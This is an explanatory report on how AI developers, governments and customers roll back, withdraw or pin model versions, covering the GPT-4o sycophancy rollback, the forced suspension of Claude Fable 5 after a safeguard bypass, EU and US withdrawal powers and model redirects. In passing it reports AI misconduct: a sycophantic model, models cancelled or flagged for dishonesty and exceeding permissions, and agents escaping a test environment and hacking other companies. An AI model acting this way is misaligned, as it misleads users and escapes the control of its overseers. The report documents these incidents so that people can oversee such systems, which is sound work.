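OpenAI therefore changed the prompt first, to limit the harm while engineers prepared a slower, more thorough correction. This order seems sensible for this kind of fault, because a prompt can include an instruction to flatter less, the change takes effect quickly, and little is lost if it only partly works. A slower rollout might not have helped much, since the users in the A/B test had already tried the model and liked it.

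Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (stating invented things as fact), deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, but promised to announce even small updates in future and to list their known limitations.

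These were promises about process, and outsiders can check only some of them. GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled seventeen months later over its honesty and its tendency to exceed its permissions, which is at least consistent with the first promise.

### Whether the restored GPT-4o was sound

A developer that rolls back a model assumes that the previous version is acceptable. OpenAI said that the restored GPT-4o had "more balanced" behaviour, but neither of its two statements gives a rate of sycophancy for either version. The previous version had also gone through a release process that did not test for sycophancy. According to OpenAI, its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update.

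There are two reasons to think the predecessor was better. First, it had already been in public use without an outcry on this scale. This is weaker evidence than it would be for most faults, because people complain sooner about a chatbot that insults them than about one that praises them. Second, it predated the combination of training changes that OpenAI blames. This is more convincing, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and a model can be sycophantic for other reasons.

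This evidence makes it likely that the rollback reduced the harm, but it doesn't show that the restored version was sound. A good test would have given both versions the same conversations, including some with people who were angry, deluded or about to do something rash, and counted how often each version went along with them. It could have shown that the restored version was fine, or that it had a milder, unmeasured form of the same fault. After the rollback, OpenAI was still testing fixes and revising its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, which suggests that it didn't consider the restored version a cure. Many people kept using GPT-4o, and some protested when the company later removed it.

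### Faults outside the weights

The GPT-4o rollback replaced the model weights, which were the source of the problem. In several other incidents, restoring old weights would not have helped, because the company found the fault elsewhere in the served configuration.

Restoring an earlier Grok model would not have removed the cause of the chatbot's abusive posts in July 2025, because the same code would have given that model the same outdated instructions. According to xAI's statement, quoted by Engadget, the faulty update was made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The team noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July but did not suspend the chatbot until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later. During that time Grok was posting in public, where each answer could reach far more people than one in a private chat. xAI later rebuilt the system around the chatbot and published its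 new system prompt.

This explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. These explanations are compatible, since the same instructions can affect differently trained models very differently. If the weekend's instructions contributed, undoing only the update of 7 July would have left part of the cause in place. Engineers can separate such causes by replaying the same posts with one change removed at a time, as Anthropic later did with the lines of Claude Code's prompt.

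Anthropic's infrastructure faults of August and September 2025 were harder to find. Besides the routing error and the compiler fault, a third fault put odd characters or broken code into some answers. The early complaints looked like normal variation in quality. The company also runs its models on three kinds of hardware, a difficulty that readers discussed in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder reports that the symptoms differed between platforms and models, and that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the faults internally. An engineer who compared one model's answers on one platform with those from the previous month might have found nothing wrong.

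Rolling back to an older model may not remove a fault if the cause lies in infrastructure that both versions share. On 12 September, Anthropic added to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that one of the faults had also affected Claude Opus 3, a model from early 2024. Its weights had not changed, but it ran on the same faulty infrastructure as newer models. A developer who blamed the latest weights and sent users back to Opus 3 could have given them a less capable model with the same fault.

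Users could not have worked this out themselves. Anthropic felt obliged to deny that it had degraded the models on purpose. In *Anthropic*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's statement that "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" and welcomes the detail of its account. Detail makes an account easier to believe, but these companies are explaining their own failures, and an infrastructure bug is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. An outside investigator would need the company's logs to check its account.

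Older weights would not have cured the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 either, since Anthropic traced those to the tool's prompt and code.

### Knight Capital and the rollback that made things worse

Undoing a change before anyone understands the fault can also spread it. The clearest example comes from ordinary software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trades. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

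Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. Knight stopped using the program's Power Peg function in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

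Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag triggered Power Peg, which had lost its counter and so kept sending orders long after the customers' requests had been met. The staff did not know which server was at fault, and in one attempt to fix the problem they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was on those servers too, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they also began sending excess orders. In all, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

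Knight removed the new code, but the orders had changed too, and the old code misread them. The removal would have been reasonable if it had restored the conditions of the week before. The staged installation had given no warning, because orders for the new programme did not arrive until 1 August. Something similar could happen to an AI agent. Suppose a new version marks a task as "approved" once the user has seen it, while the previous version treats "approved" as permission to spend money. After a rollback, the old version would treat thousands of tasks as having permission that no user had given.

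Knight also had a chance to prevent the trades. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once the trouble began, staff had no written procedure to follow. Engineers tried to repair the system while it kept trading, but disconnecting it would have stopped the losses while they looked for the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It announced a $12 million penalty, much smaller than the trading loss (SEC, 2013).

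AI developers can take the same precaution. If a system is acting in the world and its operators don't yet know why it is misbehaving, suspending it is usually safer than changing its parts one by one. The case for suspension is weaker for a chatbot with a tone problem, because users would lose a great deal and a failed patch would do little extra harm.

### Judging whether a rollback is complete

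When a company announces that it has rolled back a release, it may mean only that engineers have started to redirect traffic. Someone who has to judge whether the work is finished can ask for evidence on these points:

1. Engineers can reproduce the fault with the suspected part in place and make it disappear by taking that part out. Otherwise, they may have removed something harmless.
2. Every running copy uses the restored configuration. An automated check should cover each server, region and cloud platform, since a spot check of seven of Knight's eight servers could have found nothing wrong.
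3. No route leads back to the bad release. This includes aliases, automatic fallbacks and the next scheduled update. The developer should also have decided what happens to customers who call the bad version by its dated identifier.
4. The restored parts can correctly read whatever the new ones left behind, such as flags, stored memories and half-finished tasks.
5. Engineers have removed any emergency patch or tested it with the predecessor. A prompt written to restrain a flattering model might make an ordinary one curt.
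6. A test written for this particular fault shows an acceptable rate in the restored version, over enough conversations for a fault of that rarity. Anthropic kept its 2025 incident open for five days after reporting that it had dealt with every known cause.
7. The developer has measured the harms that the bad release had reduced, and has a plan for any that are now back.
8. Ratings that users gave the bad release stay out of training until someone has reviewed them. A thumbs-up for flattery could otherwise teach the next version to flatter.
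9. The developer has listed what the bad release wrote, stored and did while it was in service, because the rollback leaves all of that in place.

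## Withdrawal by government order

In the cases described so far, the developer decided whether to reverse a release. In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its most capable public model three days after releasing it. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, added a new classifier and brought it back 19 days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, so they are one version served in two configurations. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with safety classifiers. When these block a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions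 on average.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a press report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that it pulled both models within hours. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

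On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

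### The dispute over the bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or pull the model, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether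 his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow. It said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. When Anthropic later tested this, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

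Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But it named the models, and Amazon and the government both knew the technique and could repeat the comparison. Anthropic at first mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities in public. It added the exploit code 18 days later, though on 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that fairly describes the agency's view, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

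Much of the disagreement was about which danger to count. Anthropic compared the bypass's output with what people could already get elsewhere, and by that measure it added almost no danger. The government could reasonably worry about what else might get through, because the model behind Fable 5's classifiers is the same one Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. A narrow bypass is weak evidence that a universal one is near, but a universal one would do far more harm.

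Anthropic warned that the government would halt new releases if it applied this standard to the whole industry, because every safeguard in use has narrow bypasses. That is probably right if any narrow bypass is enough to force a model's withdrawal. A rule limited to models with Mythos-level abilities would affect far fewer models.

Some people also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But it was also worried about OpenAI's models, and that same month it asked the company, without ordering it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

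Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, but it would cover only known bypasses, and part of the government's case concerned undiscovered ones.

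### An order about foreign nationals that stopped everyone

The letter restricted foreign nationals, but Anthropic said the model it had to withdraw was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes nationality. Sorting customers by company would not have worked either, because American companies can employ foreign nationals.

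The June exemption for Mythos 5 dealt with this by listing organisations and covering their foreign employees, in wording that Tech Policy Press quotes. O'Brien and his co-authors had described this kind of allowlist in 2023. Anthropic already had a list of trusted Mythos 5 partners on 12 June, but the original order made no exception for them. If the government had approved such a list at the start, organisations that use the model to defend critical infrastructure might have kept access to it for those two weeks.

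The order also cut off people who could have helped settle the dispute. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Rozenshtein points out that controls on a model's weights could keep a developer's own foreign researchers from working on the fault the government wants repaired. An order that exempted named safety testers and repair staff would avoid both problems with little difficulty, since the developer can identify these people individually.

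### Repair by a new classifier

Anthropic could not have restored an earlier Fable, because Fable 5 was the first public model of its class. Opus 4.8 stayed in service throughout, so customers could fall back on a weaker model. The fault was in a safeguard, and Anthropic chose to fix it rather than roll back. It trained a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

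Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", as the company calls it, a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier should still produce a harmless answer. Anthropic says the Amazon finding falls within this margin. Widening the margin catches more bypasses but also blocks more ordinary work, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

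To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose users send 10 million ordinary coding requests a day and attackers try the technique 1,000 times. If the new classifier stops 99% of those attempts and wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of the ordinary requests, it blocks 990 attempts and diverts 50,000 harmless requests to a weaker model, or about 50 for each attempt blocked. That would be worthwhile if each attempt could cripple a hospital's computers, but not if Haiku 4.5 would have given the same answer. Anthropic published the blocking rate but not the rate of extra false alarms, so outsiders can't make this calculation with real numbers.

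### Customers who lost the model

Businesses that sold access to Fable 5 had to suspend it for their own customers. GitHub had begun gradually rolling out the model in Copilot, its programming assistant, on 9 June. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement telling customers that it had suspended the model in every Copilot product and that the other Claude models were unaffected.

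Moving to one of those models could take some work. Anthropic had built Fable 5 to carry out long tasks largely on its own, and InfoQ reports that its API handles reasoning differently from those of earlier models. A customer with a task half finished on Friday evening would have had to stop it or hand it to a less capable model, and software written for Fable 5's settings might have needed changes first.

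The best-documented complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting tools for lawyers. Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. Legion sued the US government on 23 June and said the suspension had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*, Legion said in its complaint that each further day disrupted the product and sidelined engineers.

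As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms, but it had used Fable 5 for three days at most and could still use Opus 4.8, as it presumably had the week before. Its better argument was that a company permanently loses competitive ground during a suspension, although this suspension also took the model away from Legion's competitors. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case never tested the government's power to issue the order.

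### Who can order a model withdrawn

As of December 2026, the main powers look like this:

| Power | Who can use it | How fast | Against whom it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | At once | US companies that host models, if courts accept the legal theory |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody can order a withdrawal under it | Government access up to 30 days before release | Developers who volunteer |
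| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | No fixed deadline | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | No withdrawal power; the attorney general can seek fines | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers of the most powerful models |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No withdrawal power; the attorney general can seek fines | Incident reports within 72 hours | Developers of the most powerful models |
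| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deletion order | The FTC, usually through a settlement | Often years after the violation | Companies that obtained or used data unlawfully |

All of these depend on a company that can carry out the order, and none can retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

### The export-control theory

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that it also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The department could therefore act quickly, and Anthropic had no chance to contest the evidence before it had to comply.

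Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but says it is unprecedented to use this ground to require a licence worldwide and for every foreign person.

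The harder legal question is whether it counts as an export when a person in Toronto sends a prompt to a computer in the United States. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. That rule would fit well if Anthropic gave a foreign employee a copy of the weights, but an ordinary user receives only an answer, and the weights never leave the company's servers.

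The department's past guidance favours Anthropic's customers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the power to control it did not already exist.

The government has two possible replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the argument that access amounts to a release because a competitor could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay questions this argument because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code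 from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology because it contains information needed to build something the rules cover. That would justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weaker basis for blocking all access unless the classifiers are too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from the rest. The parties disagreed about whether the classifiers were reliable enough.

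On balance, the critics seem to have the better reading of the existing rules. But this gave Anthropic little protection on 12 June, because a company that ignores the letter risks prosecution while it waits for a court to agree. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to give such powers a statutory basis. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that they acted after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems.

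### The voluntary US order and the state laws

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners who get it early. Officials may find a fault in that time, but the order gives them no power to stop the release or withdraw the model. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer deciding whether to volunteer will therefore have the Fable 5 case in mind.

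Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets an official order a model out of service, although a court might do so under some other law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

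Earlier drafts in both states were stricter. The New York legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. The remaining reporting duties may help officials notice a pattern of incidents, but a 15-day deadline is long for a release as short-lived as Fable 5's first.

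### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission has a clearer statutory basis. *Article 93* lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The article does not attach this condition to withdrawal, although withdrawal is the harsher step. A court would probably expect evidence at least as strong before it called a withdrawal necessary.

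The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July, delayed the act's rules for high-risk systems but left Article 93 unchanged. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations, so newer models are more likely targets for now.

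The article sets no timetable. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with informal technical talks and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Anthropic's dispute with the US government also ended in commitments, but only after the suspension. The European sequence is fairer to customers but slower to address an urgent danger.

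A provider that refuses a European Commission request to withdraw a model faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot switch off a model itself. Its request would cover the EU market, so a company could comply by blocking users there while keeping the model running elsewhere. Blocking by location is imperfect, since people can disguise where they are, but it is much easier than checking nationality.

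The Omnibus may also have given the AI Office a faster way to order a withdrawal. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it made the office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and ChatGPT is such a system. Under Article 79 of the act, the supervising authority can give the provider of a risky system at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it.

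There is no public sign that the Commission has asked anyone to withdraw a model. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office then began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers those incidents. Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

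The office may also lack the people to use its powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. To withdraw a widely used model, the office would need technical evidence that can survive a legal challenge, and a small team would struggle to gather it in the days when a withdrawal would help most.

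### Orders to delete a model

US regulators were ordering companies to destroy models years before the Fable 5 case, though for a different reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand that a company that gathered data by deceiving people delete whatever it built from that data. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*, after the practice of making wrongdoers hand over illegal profits. An early example is the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order covered both the data and algorithms derived from it.

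Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to train face-recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about when the app used face recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them. In a settlement, Everalbum agreed to destroy the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data it had taken without clear consent, and any models it had developed with that data. The settlement order became final in May 2021, nearly four years after Everalbum began training on customers' photos, and the company then had 90 days to delete the models.

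Later settlements included the same remedy. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face-recognition system, along with the models derived from them, after the system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

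These orders suit cases where a company made a model improperly. They are too slow for a chatbot that began giving dangerous answers last week, and they can make a rollback impossible, because the developer has to destroy both the old and new versions if both were trained on the unlawful data. The best-known cases involved specialised models that a company could replace at moderate cost. A developer that had included the same kind of data in a large language model's training data would have to retrain the model from the start, or persuade the FTC that some way of removing the data's influence was good enough.

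## Version pinning by customers

A business that builds on a model can protect itself from a bad release by pinning a dated snapshot, without waiting for the developer or a government to act. The business then stays on that version when new ones are released, so it also misses any corrections they contain.

### What customers receive on the day of a bad release

Suppose a provider releases a faulty version on Monday and rolls it back on Thursday.

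| The customer's software calls | Monday to Wednesday | From Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| An alias | Receives the fault automatically | Receives the predecessor again automatically |
| The predecessor's dated snapshot | Notices nothing | Notices nothing |
| The faulty version's dated snapshot | Receives the fault once the customer switches to it | Keeps the fault until the customer switches back or the provider ends access |

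Customers who pin to a new snapshot early can end up worst off. A rollback changes where the alias points but does not change the snapshot itself, so customers pinned to a faulty snapshot still have the fault after the rollback.

The risk of using an alias became widely known in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the March and June versions of GPT-4 answered some of the same questions very differently. Because they compared two versions, their study illustrates how a customer's results can change overnight when an alias moves to a new version, but it doesn't show that a fixed version drifts.

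Providers generally advise businesses to pin a model version. Google recommends that most apps in production use a specific stable version of its Gemini models. It switches its `latest` aliases with every new release and emails customers two weeks beforehand. Two weeks' notice is helpful before an upgrade but far too long to wait for a rollback. Google's definition of the aliases makes no exception for rollbacks, though the company would presumably make one. An alias can also point to a less stable model than its name suggests. In January 2026, Google pointed `gemini-pro-latest` and `gemini-flash-latest` at preview models, whereas the automatic aliases on Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, always point to a stable one.

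In September 2025, Anthropic's aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to the company's *Models overview*. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic instead gives each version one permanent identifier, so every customer who calls a newer Claude model directly is pinned to a version, even if they didn't choose to be. After a bad release, Anthropic couldn't move those customers back to the predecessor by repointing the identifier without breaking its promise to keep it fixed. It would have to ask each of them to change their code.

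### A firm decides whether to move

OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the `gpt-5-2025-08-07` snapshot on 11 December 2026, and it recommends `gpt-5.6-sol` as the replacement. An insurer that uses the old snapshot to sort incoming messages into claims, billing and complaints would need to find out whether the new model can do the job. According to a copy of OpenAI's API reference on Apidog, the company treats changes in how a model responds to prompts as compatible upgrades, and advises customers to pin a version and write their own tests.

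The insurer collects 1,000 old messages and has staff agree on the right destination for each. It adds 300 messages that report an injury or immediate danger, which must go to a person at once. Before anyone sees a result, the managers write down that the insurer will move to the new version if it sends all 300 urgent messages to a person and the results on the other 1,000 rule out a drop in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points.

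The old version gets 940 of the 1,000 right and the new one 930. The two disagree about 70 messages: the old version alone is right on 40 of them, and the new version alone on 30. The margin of error on the difference, at 95% confidence, is about

1.96 × √(40 + 30) / 1,000 = 1.6 percentage points

The new version is therefore between 2.6 points worse and 0.6 points better, and it passes. With only 400 messages and the same proportions, the margin would have been 2.6 points, and the insurer could not have ruled out a loss of 3.6 points.

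The new version also handles all 300 urgent messages correctly. When a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 1%. An insurer may not be satisfied with that when people are hurt. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 urgent messages, which the insurer may not have, so it would be sensible to add a simple keyword check outside the model.

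Engineers usually have to adjust the prompt for a new version, and if they keep adjusting it until the test passes, the score will overstate real performance. The insurer should hold back some of the messages until the prompt is final.

The customer then sends 5% of live messages to the new version for a week before moving the rest. If it finishes by early November, it has a month in which it can return to the old snapshot by changing one line of code. It can carry out this rollback alone, but only until the snapshot shuts down.

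Two other OpenAI closures complicate the timetable. The company planned to shut down its Evals platform, where customers could store and run such tests, on 30 November, eleven days before the snapshot. Its reusable prompts, which customers store with OpenAI and call by reference, were to end the same day. A firm that relied on both should first move its tests and prompts into its own files and rerun them on the old snapshot, because if it changes everything at once and the score drops, it won't know which change caused the drop.

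The test also has to match what the software can do. A model that only sorts messages can do little harm. But if the insurer's software could also issue refunds, a sorting test would not reveal GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to go beyond its authorised target. The insurer would need test cases in which the correct action is to stop and ask.

Sometimes the replacement model performs worse for a customer than the one being retired. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on internal benchmarks even after prompt changes, and another said that 3.1 Flash-Lite fell far short. Neither published the results, but a generally better model could quite plausibly be worse at one firm's narrow task. A firm with a test set ready has months to look for another supplier.

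### The GPT-4o version without a snapshot

Customers can pin only the versions that a provider offers as snapshots. On 27 March 2025, OpenAI said that the updated GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT was available to API customers as `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and that it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, reports that the dated model never appeared. The newest GPT-4o snapshot is still `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, and OpenAI removed the `chatgpt-4o-latest` alias on 17 February 2026.

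Developers had some warning, since OpenAI recommended other models for most integrations and offered this one for trying out its latest chat improvements. Keeping a snapshot of every update would also require a lot of hardware. But both the flattering version of April 2025 and the version OpenAI restored came after the last snapshot, so outsiders can't compare the two to measure how much the rollback helped, though OpenAI still could if it kept the weights.

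### Requests that go to another model

A customer who selects one model version may still get answers from another. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a router that could send some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation. Wu describes this as one of the grievances of GPT-4o's users.

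Routing certain messages from a faulty version to another model can correct the fault for people who would never have switched voluntarily, while leaving their other conversations with the version they like. But it also makes the faulty version harder to study, because someone who tests GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a distressed message may be measuring GPT-5 instead.

Google has redirected API customers too. In May 2025, developers correctly complained that a dated name, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, had started to return a newer model. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced for Google on 6 May that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)", so customers didn't need to do anything. The developers also said Google had made the change silently, which was only partly fair, because Google announced it publicly the same day, though apparently not before.

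The redirect didn't apply everywhere. A user in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) found that responses from the free experimental version still carried the March label. In another forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer sent requests to both dated previews on Google Cloud's Vertex AI with randomness minimized. The two previews returned different text, token counts and probabilities, while the March preview's results matched those of the March experimental version. This is good evidence that the original March model was still running on Vertex AI.

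The evidence that quality fell for customers is weaker. One developer in that thread said the firm's internal tests now failed in many cases, and another said comparing legal texts no longer worked. But satisfied people rarely join a complaint thread, and the user who asked about the remapping called the new version stunning. Some customers' software probably got worse, and none of them had agreed to the change.

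In the autumn of 2026, Google also began redirecting several stable models. It could say that a preview carries a weaker promise than a stable version, but it defines stable models only as ones that "usually don't change". The October dates come from Google, and the December dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements.

| Name in the customer's code | Model that answers | From |
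|---|---|---|
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 8 October |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | `gemini-3.6-flash` | 8 October |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | 1 December |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | `gemini-3.5-flash-lite` | 1 December |
| `gemini-4-argon` | `gemini-4-carbon` | 15 December |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks. Google had said on 18 September that the 2.5 models were not deprecated, then announced their redirection on 2 November. After a redirection, customers pay the new model's rates. Even where the rates are the same, as with Argon and Carbon, the bill can rise because the new model may use more tokens for reasoning.

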